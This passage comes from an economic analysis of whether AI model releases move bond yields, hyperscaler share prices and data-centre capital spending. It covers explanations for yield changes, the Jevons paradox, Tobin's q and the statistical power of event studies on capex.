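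**Fewer extreme outcomes.** The same 0.098 points could instead be a fall in d, the annual probability of extinction or limitless abundance. Over 30 releases, d would have fallen by 2.93 points. Since a probability cannot be negative, investors would have had to start with a d of at least 2.93%, and progress in AI would have had to lower it. Andrews and Farboodi also have evidence that this cannot be the whole explanation. Either event would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. That price did move, and more clearly at longer maturities.

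Both explanations become odder when open releases are included, because the model then implies that investors expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes after a closed release, but more after an open release based on similar technology.

In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI moves wealth towards shareholders, while people who rely on safe bonds gain little and may lose wages, so they pay more for safe bonds. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the bond manager PIMCO, gives the simpler explanation that households save more when they fear for their jobs. Andrews and Farboodi's finding about uncertainty doesn't rule this out, because it concerns growth in the whole economy, not the risk to one person's job.

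Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, reaches lower interest rates by another route. AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it as they get richer. In the long run the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold it. But while companies are still building, their demand for funds pushes the rate up. The timing is a problem for this explanation. If investors expected a boom lasting several years, yields on five-year bonds should rise around releases even as 30-year yields fall. In fact five-year yields fell too, and around the releases that brought forecasts closer, the inflation-protected bonds with the shortest maturities fell most.

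Explanations based on who gains from AI best fit the difference between open and closed releases. Profits from a closed model go to a few companies and their shareholders, who save much of them, whereas an open model spreads the gains among users, who may spend more. Björkegren mentions beliefs about who will gain as one possible cause, but nobody has tested this.

In the post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending does not. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if annual productivity growth is 0.1 points lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Kung, Paron and Lustig calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower ten-year yields by about 70 basis points if markets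 priced it in fully.

Around 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 6.6 basis points in three days. By the paper's calculation, that corresponds to about 0.01 points of extra growth per release, or 0.16 points for all 17. These numbers are modest and plausible, an advantage over the first two explanations. But the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around releases, and corporate yields fell about as much as government yields. Safer public finances would lower corporate yields too if they reduced expected inflation, but then an open model that raised productivity should also lower yields, and yields rose around open releases.

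Björkegren suggests that open models let many more kinds of company invest in AI, by training their own versions or building private computing clusters. Large technology companies can pay for much of their spending from profits, but smaller companies would have to borrow, which would raise yields.

Extra company borrowing could explain only a small part of the rise in real yields around open releases. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that real long-term rates rise by about 25 basis points when the projected government deficit rises by 1% of GDP, which is at the high end of the research they review. If company borrowing had the same effect, the 6.8-basis-point rise around an open release would require about $80 billion of extra borrowing a year. For 23 releases, that comes to nearly $1.9 trillion a year, more than twice what the five biggest spenders on data centres plan to spend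 in 2026. The lower estimates in that research would require even more.

Federal Reserve officials also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise the natural rate because companies will invest more and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, considers AI "structurally disinflationary", which would allow lower rates. The fall in expected inflation around closed releases fits Warsh's view, but the rise around open ones does not.

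### What yields imply about AI investment

A fall in yields can accompany either more investment or less. Suppose each percentage-point rise in the interest rate raises saving by $200 billion a year and lowers investment by the same amount. If news about AI makes people save an extra $60 billion, the rate falls by 0.15 points and investment rises by $30 billion. If the news instead makes companies want to invest $60 billion less, the rate also falls by 0.15 points, but investment falls by $30 billion.

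| Explanation | Yields | Likely effect on AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Fall | Less, because AI seems less useful |
| Extreme outcomes seem less likely | Fall | Unclear: distant profits are worth more, but AI may seem less powerful |
| Gains go to people who save | Fall, perhaps after a rise | More, unless investors demand much higher returns on risky assets |
| Government debt becomes safer | Fall | More, because companies also expect faster growth |
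| More companies borrow after open releases | Rise | More, mostly outside the hyperscalers |

Yields that rise around open releases are just as ambiguous, because people may be saving less, which would leave less money for data centres. Prices alone cannot separate these cases, but data on how much companies borrow and invest would help.

Yields on safe government bonds can also be a poor guide to the cost of financing risky projects, which can rise while those yields fall. In Maresca's model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20% as the safe rate falls to nearly zero. If the total return that shareholders require rose from 7% to 20%, Wachter and Wachter's formula implies that the capital stock companies want would fall by more than 40%, assuming a capital share of one third, equipment that wears out at 20% a year and no offsetting rise in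 productivity.

Even if the required return on a data centre fell one for one with government yields, the effect would be small. In the same formula, a fall of 15 basis points from a required return of 10% raises the desired capital stock by about 0.75%. Companies must earn 30% a year here to cover both the required return and the wear on equipment, and 0.15 points is a small part of that. A fall ten times as large would raise the desired stock by about 8%, still less than the 13% from raising the chance of a productivity boom from 10% to 20%.

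## From share prices to capital spending

Changes in government bond yields have only a small effect on AI investment, so a model release that changes spending a great deal must do so mainly by changing the profits companies expect from AI. Share prices reflect those profits more directly than bond yields do. DeepSeek's R1 is the obvious test of whether spending follows share prices, because prices moved so much. On 27 January 2025, shares in chipmakers and electricity suppliers fell as if companies were about to buy much less AI hardware, but by 6 February the four largest hyperscalers had all announced plans to buy more.

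### Capital spending plans after DeepSeek R1

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent $246 billion in 2024 and planned to spend more than $320 billion in 2025, The Irish Times reported. Two of the four companies had announced their plans before chip shares fell. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

| Company | Plan announced | Spent in 2024 | Planned for 2025 | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
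| Microsoft | Early January 2025 | 76 | 80 (year to June 2025) | 118 |
| Meta | 24 January | 39 | 60–65 | 72 |
| Alphabet | 4 February | 53 | 75 | 91 |
| Amazon | 6 February | 83 | Over 100 | 132 |

Microsoft's plan covers its fiscal year, while its spending figures cover calendar years and include finance leases, so the two are not directly comparable.

Microsoft's $80 billion was "not a huge surprise", according to GeekWire, because the company had already spent $20 billion in the first quarter of that fiscal year and had told investors to expect increases. Meta's plan was more of a surprise. The middle of its range was 22% above the $51.3 billion that analysts had expected, according to *Zuckerberg sees Meta 2025 Capex at $60bn to $65bn in 2025* (2025). To Vima (2025), carrying a Wall Street Journal report, put the gap at roughly 70%. That figure may use the wrong year's forecast, since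 $65 billion is 70% more than the $38.2 billion analysts had expected for 2024 (Fortune, 2025). UBS (2025) put Alphabet's $75 billion at almost 30% above market expectations, which implies a forecast of about $58 billion.

None of this shows that DeepSeek raised spending. Before chip shares fell, Meta had announced a plan 22% above the forecast, so a large surprise was not unusual that season. Alphabet announced its $75 billion plan 15 days after R1's release, and a company is unlikely to draw up a budget that large so quickly. The gap between a plan and the forecasts reflects everything analysts did not know about the company, including how many cloud customers were waiting for capacity.

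The plans don't rule out an effect from DeepSeek either, because nobody outside the companies knows what they would have announced without R1. According to The Irish Times' figures, about $45 billion of the planned $74 billion increase came from Alphabet and Amazon, the only two companies that announced their plans after the fall. Both could still have announced record spending if R1 had led them to cut their increases by a quarter.

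UBS raised its 2025 forecast for the four companies from $280 billion to $302 billion after they reported, and concluded that cheap models posed a limited threat to spending in the near term. The new forecast mostly reflects the companies' own announcements, which came between the two forecasts, so it is less useful evidence than a before-and-after comparison can be. Actual spending in 2025 was far above the plans, and by then labs had released dozens of other models.

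The timing in China looks more suggestive. On 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1's release, Alibaba announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than in the previous decade. But that is about 32 billion yuan a quarter, roughly the same as Alibaba's total capex in the last quarter of 2024, before R1. Capex in that quarter was well above the previous quarter's, though, and might not have stayed that high. R1 probably mattered more in China than in the United States, because many Chinese companies adopted it quickly and needed somewhere to run it. American export controls also limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they wanted to invest.

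### When cheaper AI needs more computing

Hyperscaler executives argued that DeepSeek would help their companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would add to demand, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella predicted "exponentially more demand" as AI became more efficient. They had a motive to say so, having just announced record spending, but the argument dates back to 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

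If the price of a task falls by the same fraction as the computing it needs, total computing grows only when the elasticity of demand, e, is above one. If the computing per task falls to a fraction c of what it was and the price to a different fraction p, then

computing used changes by a factor of c × p^(−e)

The break-even elasticity, at which total computing stays the same, is ln c / ln p. The fractions c and p can easily differ because a developer's price covers staff, sales and profit as well as the cost of computing, including electricity. In all three cases in the table, computing per task falls by 90%. The last two columns assume an elasticity of 1.1.

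| Price per task | Break-even elasticity | Computing used | Customers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 90% | 1.0 | 26% more | 26% more |
| Falls by 54%, because 40% of the old price covered other costs | 3.0 | 77% less | 8% more |
| Falls by 97%, because competition also cuts profit margins | 0.66 | 4.7 times as much | 42% more |

R1 may have been closest to the last case, since it cost about a thirtieth as much to use as OpenAI's comparable model and part of that gap was probably OpenAI's margin. Computing then grows even if demand is not very elastic. But customers pay about 70% less for each unit of computing, which makes new data centres harder to justify. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple test of whether they pay:

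AI revenue ≥ capex / L + running costs + r × invested capital

Here L is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the cost of capital. More demand for computing satisfies this condition only if the revenue grows with it.

Estimates of elasticity are too close to one to settle the matter. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated a short-run elasticity just above one and saw little scope for the Jevons paradox. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process), found demand inelastic overall, although some very cheap models attracted so many new tasks that total use rose. For ordinary cloud computing, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013 and more recent estimates mostly between 0.5 and 0.94. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*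 (2026) argues, without measuring it, that the elasticity for AI should exceed one because lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

Growth in token use is poor evidence on its own that lower prices increase use. Coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted token prices fell. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) could not establish whether cheaper tokens increased use per request. Its estimates of the effect ranged from −0.12 to +0.19, depending on the method. People give harder work to better models, which raises token use regardless of price.

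Small changes in the demand for computing can cause large changes in capital spending. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity and a quarter of it wears out each year, so it normally buys 25 units. If it needs 26% more computing within a year, it has to buy 51 units, about double the usual number. If it needs 10% less, it buys only 15. Chipmakers' shares can therefore react strongly to a modest change in expected use.

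In October 2026, Meta said it expected to improve the cost efficiency of Muse, its AI agent, more than tenfold within a year. In the same results, it raised the bottom of its forecast range for 2026 capital spending by $5 billion.

### Why companies might follow share prices

The standard theory of investment starts from Tobin's q, named after the economist James Tobin. It is the market value of a company's capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If q is above one, another dollar of equipment adds more than a dollar to the company's value, so the company should invest until the advantage disappears. Expanding quickly is expensive, however, and in the simplest version of the theory the investment rate is

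I / K = δ + (q − 1) / φ

where I is investment, K is the capital stock, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and φ measures how costly it is to expand quickly. Suppose that δ is 25%, φ is 20 and q is 2, so the company invests 30% of its capital stock each year. If its shares fell by 17%, q would drop to 1.66 and the investment rate to 28.3%.

Nvidia, whose shares fell 17%, does not build the data centres. Microsoft's shares closed only 2.1% lower on 27 January, and with the same illustrative figures the theory implies a cut of 0.7% in its investment, or less than $0.6 billion of an $80 billion budget. Meta's shares rose. The hyperscalers' plans are therefore consistent with their own share prices but conflict with Nvidia's, which reflects how much investors expect the hyperscalers to buy over many years and Nvidia's expected margin on those sales. Investors may have been wrong, or they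 may have expected lower chip prices or a fall in orders after 2025.

A company's share price is also an imperfect measure of q. The relevant number is marginal q, the value of one more data centre, while the share price gives average q, the average value of everything the company owns. The economist Fumio Hayashi showed in 1982 that the two are equal if markets are competitive and doubling a company's inputs doubles its output. Neither assumption fits Alphabet, whose value includes the profits of a dominant search engine. A model that threatened those profits would lower average q even if it made new data centres more valuable.

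Managers might also respond to share prices because they learn from them. Managers know their own costs and technology, but investors as a group may know more about customers and rivals. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2007), in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, found that investment follows share prices more closely when those prices contain more company-specific information, as one would expect if managers were learning from them.

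If managers learn from share prices, they may also react to price movements that carry no real information. *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues, 2019) studied price falls that occurred because mutual funds had to sell shares to repay their own investors. Companies cut investment after such falls in their competitors' shares, apparently because managers could not tell them from falls caused by real bad news. *Which Firms Follow the Market?* (Bakke and Whited, 2010) found instead that investment responds to genuine information in share prices but not to mispricing, especially at large companies. It is therefore unclear whether an overreaction to a model release would change spending, though it probably would not at companies as large as the hyperscalers.

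Share prices matter more to companies that need to raise money. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, found that investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices at the fifth of companies most dependent on selling new shares as at the least dependent fifth. For years the hyperscalers could pay for data centres from their profits, so they could more easily ignore their share prices. But the free cash flow of the four largest spenders (cash from operations minus capex) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that free cash flow was negative in the third quarter at four of the five biggest spenders, a group that includes SpaceX. A fall in share prices would probably affect their spending more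 now than in January 2025.

### AI exposure and later capital spending

The most direct evidence linking share prices with later capex comes from a study mainly about jobs, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). It measured each American company's exposure to AI, called its AI beta, much as *AI Premium* did, but over 26 weeks of share prices instead of 13. It fixed the betas on 26 September 2025, three days before Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, its coding agent. It then compared each company's capex over three quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026 with the same quarters a year earlier.

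Among 1,323 companies, a one-standard-deviation higher beta was associated with about 9.6% higher capex, controlling for the previous year's spending (t = 4.03). The regression compares companies within the same industry and controls for nine characteristics, including size, profitability, sales growth and recent share returns. It also includes each company's agentic beta, a similar measure based only on the use of AI agents. Agentic beta had no significant link with capex (t = 0.33), and neither beta had a significant link with research spending.

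The result is an association and may not be causal. Investors may already have known in September which companies were about to expand. A maker of data-centre equipment with a growing order book would have both a high AI beta and rising capex, without either causing the other. The researchers checked that companies with high agentic betas had not been changing their job advertisements before the release, but the capex regression compares only two periods, so it cannot rule out an earlier trend in capex. Other events could also have affected exposed companies differently from the rest. In July 2025, for example, Congress restored an immediate tax deduction for the full cost of new equipment.

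The release explains little of the result. Claude Code was a product for AI agents, but higher capex was associated with the broad AI beta rather than the agentic one. The beta also measures how a company's shares usually behave, not how they moved when the product came out, so the study does not test whether a jump in the share price leads to more spending.

It also gives little information about the hyperscalers, because each company counts equally and five companies are 0.4% of the sample. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) also found that a few companies' spending differed from the broader pattern. It scored how deeply companies had adopted AI, using their annual reports from 2016 to 2025, and found no significant relationship between adoption and capex relative to revenue. The technology sector's huge capex came from fewer than six companies over two years.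 Both studies can be right, because a company's shares can move with AI use even if the company doesn't use AI heavily.

### From spending back to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter instead start from the spending and work out what managers must believe for it to break even. From this, they estimate that an AI boom multiplies productivity by about 2.7.

They start with the five largest spenders' capex in 2022, $155 billion, and assume that AI equipment wears out at 25% a year. If the companies were only replacing worn-out equipment that year, they had a capital stock of 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. A boom that multiplies productivity by B also multiplies the stock they want by B. In the first year they build up to the new level, and for the next three they replace what wears out. Total investment over the four years is then

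620 × (1.75B − 0.75)

Actual and projected capex from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives B ≈ 2.7. The required return on capital cancels out, so the estimate does not depend on the level of interest rates as long as it stays constant.

The projection for 2027 accounts for 44% of that total, and no company had issued formal guidance for that year. The same method gives a B of about 2.0 if the calculation stops at 2026. B also varies widely between companies, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, although all five are investing in much the same technology. A small company hoping to take customers from larger ones can want far more capital without expecting a bigger boom. The calculation also miscounts price rises as extra equipment.

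Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be wrong. They also cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes most of the market. Each company invests as if it might win, so together they invest too much, and the spending overstates what any of them should expect from the technology. Caution or a wish to protect a monopoly would bias the estimate downward.

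The method cannot identify which release, if any, changed managers' beliefs, because it treats the boom as a single event before 2024. It does give a sense of scale. Adding $90 billion to total investment, about the amount the four largest spenders added to their 2026 guidance between January and July, raises B only from 2.69 to 2.77. One release would account for some of that change, possibly very little.

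### Delays, shortages and rivals

Even if a release changes what managers want to build, capital spending can be slow to reflect it, because data centres take years to build. Alphabet spent about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. A company can change its server orders much sooner than a building under construction, so any quick response to a release would probably show up in servers first.

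Leases add to the delay. Besides its purchase commitments, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun at the end of September 2026. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet started rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as its 2031 fiscal year. Meta will start paying rent on data centres in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029. A release in 2025 could have influenced some of these contracts while hardly changing that year's capital spending.

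When supplies are short, higher demand may not raise capital spending for a while. *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said in February 2026 that the bottleneck had moved from chips to energy and then to buildings. If a company wants to spend $190 billion but its suppliers can deliver only $170 billion worth, a model release that raises its desired spending to $200 billion leaves its capex unchanged. The release may also raise the price of chips, in which case capex rises without adding computing capacity.

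Rivalry can make share prices and capex move in opposite directions. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes cloud companies' capex as partly defensive, because a company that does not invest may lose customers and partnerships with AI labs. For example, a rival's new model might reduce the value of a $100 billion cloud business to $70 billion unless the company spends $20 billion to catch up. If it spends the money and keeps its customers, the business is worth $80 billion after the cost. Spending is the better choice, so the release lowers the company's value by 20% and raises its capex by $20 billion. This could happen often, because there are only a few large spenders and each reacts to the others.

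### How investors respond to spending plans

Share prices also react to capital spending, which makes it hard to tell which is moving the other. In early 2025, Alphabet's shares fell 8% the day after it announced its spending plan, and Amazon's fell by as much as 7% in after-hours trading. Investors may have been reacting to the higher spending, but both companies had also just published disappointing figures, Alphabet on cloud growth and Amazon on expected sales.

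Microsoft's results help to separate the effect of spending news from that of weak cloud growth. Microsoft had announced its $80 billion spending plan weeks before it reported results at the end of January, so the results brought no comparable surprise about that year's spending. Its cloud growth was weak, however, and its shares were about 6% lower a week later. Disappointing cloud figures alone might therefore explain most of Alphabet's fall. The size of that fall also supports this explanation. Alphabet lost about $200 billion in market value, while its planned capex was only about $17 billion higher than analysts had expected. Even if investors thought the extra $17 billion would be entirely wasted, that would explain only about a twelfth of the loss, unless they took it as a sign of many more years of overspending.

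Share-price reactions to results in October 2025 were similarly mixed. In *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?*, Kahn (2025) described how Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all reported rising capex. Alphabet's shares rose after its cloud revenue grew by 32%. Meta's fell 9% before the market opened, because it planned to spend even more in 2026 and had gained less new revenue from its spending. The reaction of Microsoft's shares was in between. Investors seem to judge capex by the revenue that comes with it, so share prices don't react in a fixed way to an extra billion dollars of spending.

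A year later the amounts were larger, but the effect of spending plans on share prices was no easier to isolate. On 30 October 2026, after the big spenders had reported earnings, the Nasdaq index fell 2.9% and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed the fall partly to the big spenders' plans and partly to poor guidance from the chipmaker Intel. According to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, Alphabet had just reported record quarterly capex of $51.4 billion and negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

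A fall in a hyperscaler's share price can be a sign of more capex. If the shares fell after the company reported higher capex, and a lab released a model in the same week, a researcher who took the fall as bad news for AI investment could get even the direction of the change wrong.

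## Measuring the effect on spending directly

A researcher can study spending instead of prices and test whether companies spend more after a model release than they would have without it. Capex is easy to observe, but a comparison is hard to find because labs release models in almost every quarter and a handful of companies do most of the spending.

### A regression of spending on releases

The usual method is the local projection, which estimates a separate regression for each number of quarters ahead. Jordà and Taylor (2024), in *Local Projections*, recommend using growth since the quarter before the event as the outcome. For capex, this gives

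log Cₜ₊ₕ − log Cₜ₋₁ = αₕ + βₕ × Sₜ + γₕ × Xₜ + vₜ₊ₕ

- C is capex, t is the quarter of the release and h is the number of quarters after it. The left side is roughly the growth in capex from the quarter before the release to h quarters after it.
- Sₜ is the number of releases in quarter t. In a simpler version it is 1 if there was any release and 0 if there was none.
- Xₜ stands for control variables known before the release, such as earlier capex growth and earlier releases, and γₕ measures how well they predict later growth.
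- αₕ is the growth to expect when Sₜ and the controls are all zero.
- vₜ₊ₕ is everything else that affected capex.

If β₄ is 0.02, capex a year after a release is about 2% higher than it would have been with one release fewer. Plotting β₀, β₁, β₂ and so on shows how the effect develops. If a release only brought forward data-centre construction, the coefficients would be positive for a few quarters and negative later. The coefficients also include the effects of any later releases that the first one provoked, such as a model that a rival rushed out in response.

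This reading requires releases to be unrelated to everything in v, which is doubtful. Spending also causes releases, since a lab can't train a larger model until someone has built the data centre for it. Like the regressions for bond yields, this one assumes that every release has the same effect and that these effects add up. The errors are correlated because five-quarter growth rates from consecutive starting quarters have four quarters in common. Standard errors that ignore this are usually too small.

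### Only one quarter without a release

The table shows how many of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 release dates fall in each quarter, with Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from January 2025 to December 2024.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

On the original dates, 11 of the 13 quarters contain a release. After the correction, 12 do. The only quarter without a listed release is the spring of 2023, but Google announced its PaLM 2 model that May. The list also covers only closed models from four labs.

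With a yes-or-no measure of releases, the estimate therefore depends on whatever else happened in one quarter. According to *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*, an unsigned compilation of company figures, Meta and Amazon spent less that spring than in the quarter before, while Microsoft spent more. Meta was cutting costs, and the regression would count its savings as an effect of having no new model.

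The comparison gets worse at longer horizons. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) points out that in local projections on panel data, units that count as untreated at the start may receive the treatment before the outcome is measured. The only untreated quarter here was followed by one with a release, since Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023. The regression would then compare spending at different delays after a release.

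Studying each company separately adds little, because all of them face the same releases in the same quarter. They also face the same chip shortages, component prices and tax changes. If the growth rates of N companies have a typical correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

where σ² is the variance for one company. With five companies and a correlation of 0.5, the average is only as precise as that of 1.7 independent companies. Adding a separate constant for each quarter would remove the shared shocks, but also any shared effect of a release.

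### The smallest effect a study could detect

The calculation needs an estimate of how much capex varies for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the five largest spenders' capex grew by 72% a year from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. An interval that narrow implies that capex in a typical quarter was about 5% above or below the trend. If these deviations are independent, growth between two quarters typically differs from its average by 5% × √2, or about 7%. This may be too low, because the figures in *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* give about 9% for the four largest companies, though they mix definitions of capex.

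The standard error of the difference between quarters with and without a release is then

7% × √(1/12 + 1/1) ≈ 7.3%

A study has an 80% chance of finding an effect that is significant at the 5% level if the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. The table compares this design with three others.

| Design | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 quarters with a release, 1 without | 7.3% | 20% |
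| 11 with, 2 without (uncorrected dates) | 5.4% | 15% |
| 7 with, 6 without (hypothetical) | 3.9% | 11% |
| Number of releases in each quarter | 1.4% | 3.9% per release |

For comparison, growth of 72% a year is about 14.5% a quarter. If the releases on the list had caused all of it in equal parts, each would have added about 6%. A typical quarter with releases has two or three, which together would have added about 15%. Cloud demand, rising component prices and competition must account for much of the growth, so a tenth of these figures, or 0.6% per release and 1.5% per quarter with releases, seems more plausible. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the effect.

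The five companies spent $141 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. At that level, the plausible effect of 1.5% is about $2 billion, and the smallest detectable effect is about $29 billion. Even if releases had caused all the growth in capex, the first design would have only about an even chance of detecting it. It would detect a 1.5% effect about 5.5% of the time, barely above its false positive rate. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 680 quarters, or 170 years, even if half of them had no releases.

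Counting releases looks much better in the table because it uses the differences between busy and quiet quarters. But releases became more frequent over the period, so the regression would attribute to releases any acceleration in spending that had other causes. Even 3.9% is more than six times the plausible effect of a single release.

### Measures closer to the decision

Monthly data allow more comparisons, since 15 of the 38 months from November 2022 to December 2025 have no release on the list. Some monthly, weekly and daily measures also respond sooner than capex. The lags in the table are approximate.

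| Measure | How often | Lag behind the spending decision | What else affects it | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' capex forecasts | Any day, but mostly after company results | Days, or none if analysts foresee the decision | Company announcements, forecasts that analysts have not updated | Averages appear in the news, but dated histories usually need a subscription |
| Guidance surprises | Up to four times a year per company | Weeks to months | Component prices, late deliveries, analysts' mistakes | Guidance is free, forecasts often not |
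| Revenue of Taiwanese chip and server makers | Monthly | One to four quarters | Phones, PCs, exchange rates, prices | Free |
| Korean chip exports | Every ten days or so | One to three quarters | Memory prices, phones, number of working days | Free |
| Bond issues for data centres | Irregular, with exact dates | Weeks to a year | Interest rates, refinancing of old debt | Public bonds yes, private loans often not |
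| Building permits and power requests | Irregular | Months after choosing a site, but before most spending | Speculative and duplicate applications | Scattered among local authorities and utilities |
| Rental prices of AI chips | Continuous | None, since prices can move before companies decide | New chips, supply, long-term contracts | Posted prices only |
| Token use | Daily or weekly | None, for the same reason | Longer requests, switching between models | Partial |

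Analysts' capex forecasts are the closest substitute for a share price, because analysts can change them the day after a release. They also cover years for which companies have not given figures. In October 2026, the largest spenders said only that their capex would rise substantially in 2027, as Fitzgerald reported, while the consensus for that year in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* was about $1.1 trillion. A guidance surprise, the company's figure minus the forecast just before it, is less useful because it includes everything analysts had missed since the last report and leaves out any release they had already taken into account.

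Researchers can also derive capex from other forecasts. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) started from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing hardware, and added the cost of buildings and power to reach $765 billion of AI capex for 2026. The fixed share is a problem for event studies because a model release can change Nvidia's share. If Nvidia's revenue were $300 billion, the method would put total spending on computing hardware at $400 billion. But if a successful Gemini model had led customers to use Google's own chips and lowered Nvidia's share to 70%, the total would be $429 billion, and the method would miss $29 billion of investment.

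Taiwanese and Korean figures are valuable because the companies that build AI hardware are concentrated there. Carpinelli and colleagues list the chipmaker TSMC and several server assemblers, including Quanta, Wiwynn and Foxconn, and Korea's Samsung also makes chips. Listed companies in Taiwan publish their monthly revenue by the tenth of the following month. But a sale in June may reflect an order from the previous autumn, so the researcher would have to guess the delay. Higher component prices also raise suppliers' revenue without adding any computing power, and Fitzgerald noted in April 2026 that executives' main complaint had shifted from capacity shortages to soaring component costs.

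These monthly series are not precise enough either. If a supplier's monthly growth typically deviates from its average by 10%, comparing the 23 months that have a release with the 15 that don't gives a standard error of about 3.3%, so the smallest detectable effect is about 9%.

Bond issues have exact dates, but they tend to follow company results. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on 30 October 2025, the day after it reported, and Alphabet sold $20 billion on 9 February 2026, days after its own results. Some borrowing does not appear in a hyperscaler's accounts. Also in October 2025, Meta helped set up a separate company that borrowed $27.3 billion to build a data centre in Louisiana.

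Permits and requests for grid connections come before most of the spending, but developers often ask several utilities for power for one project, and many proposed data centres never get built. The US Census Bureau's monthly estimate of spending on data-centre construction counts only real projects, but it records them later and leaves out the chips. Signed leases that have not yet begun are another early sign, but companies report them only with their quarterly or annual accounts. The five largest spenders had $662 billion of these leases, according to a Moody's figure in *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*.

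Chip rental prices could help show whether cheaper models increase the demand for computing. The number of chips in use hardly changes within a few weeks, so rents should rise if a cheap model increases total demand and fall if it reduces it. Cloud companies post hourly prices online, though large customers negotiate their own. New chips also affect prices. The resale value of systems built on Nvidia's H100 chips fell by 30–40% within a year of the next generation's arrival. Lee and Greenbaum found in May 2026 that older Nvidia chips still commanded high rents, but could not tell whether this reflected lasting value or a temporary shortage.

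### Use of existing models after a rival's release

Token use is a close proxy for computing demand, and evidence already exists on how it responds to releases. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly use on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The median leading model lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks, counting from a month after launch, and 96% within a year. Developers rarely changed these models' prices, so the losses came from customers moving elsewhere.

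Existing models lost a similar share of revenue whether or not a rival had just released a model, so a simple event study could overstate the effect of rivals' releases. In the four weeks after another lab released a model of comparable or greater ability, an existing model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average compared with the four weeks before. In four-week periods without such a release, the average fall was about 21%. As with capex, releases are so frequent that there is little to compare them with. There were only 310 periods without a rival's release, against 9,306 cases of a model facing one.

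Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at which models gained the lost share. Newer models from other labs took about four fifths of it, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch between one developer's models. This is better evidence that rivals cause the decline than the event study is, but it relies on a model of how customers choose.

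A model can lose share without using fewer chips. The platform's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less in dollars. Customers who switch models may also just move their work from Amazon's data centres to Google's. Borri and colleagues cite research on the coding tool Cursor which found that people use AI agents much more after new models come out, so releases may raise total use as well as redistribute it.

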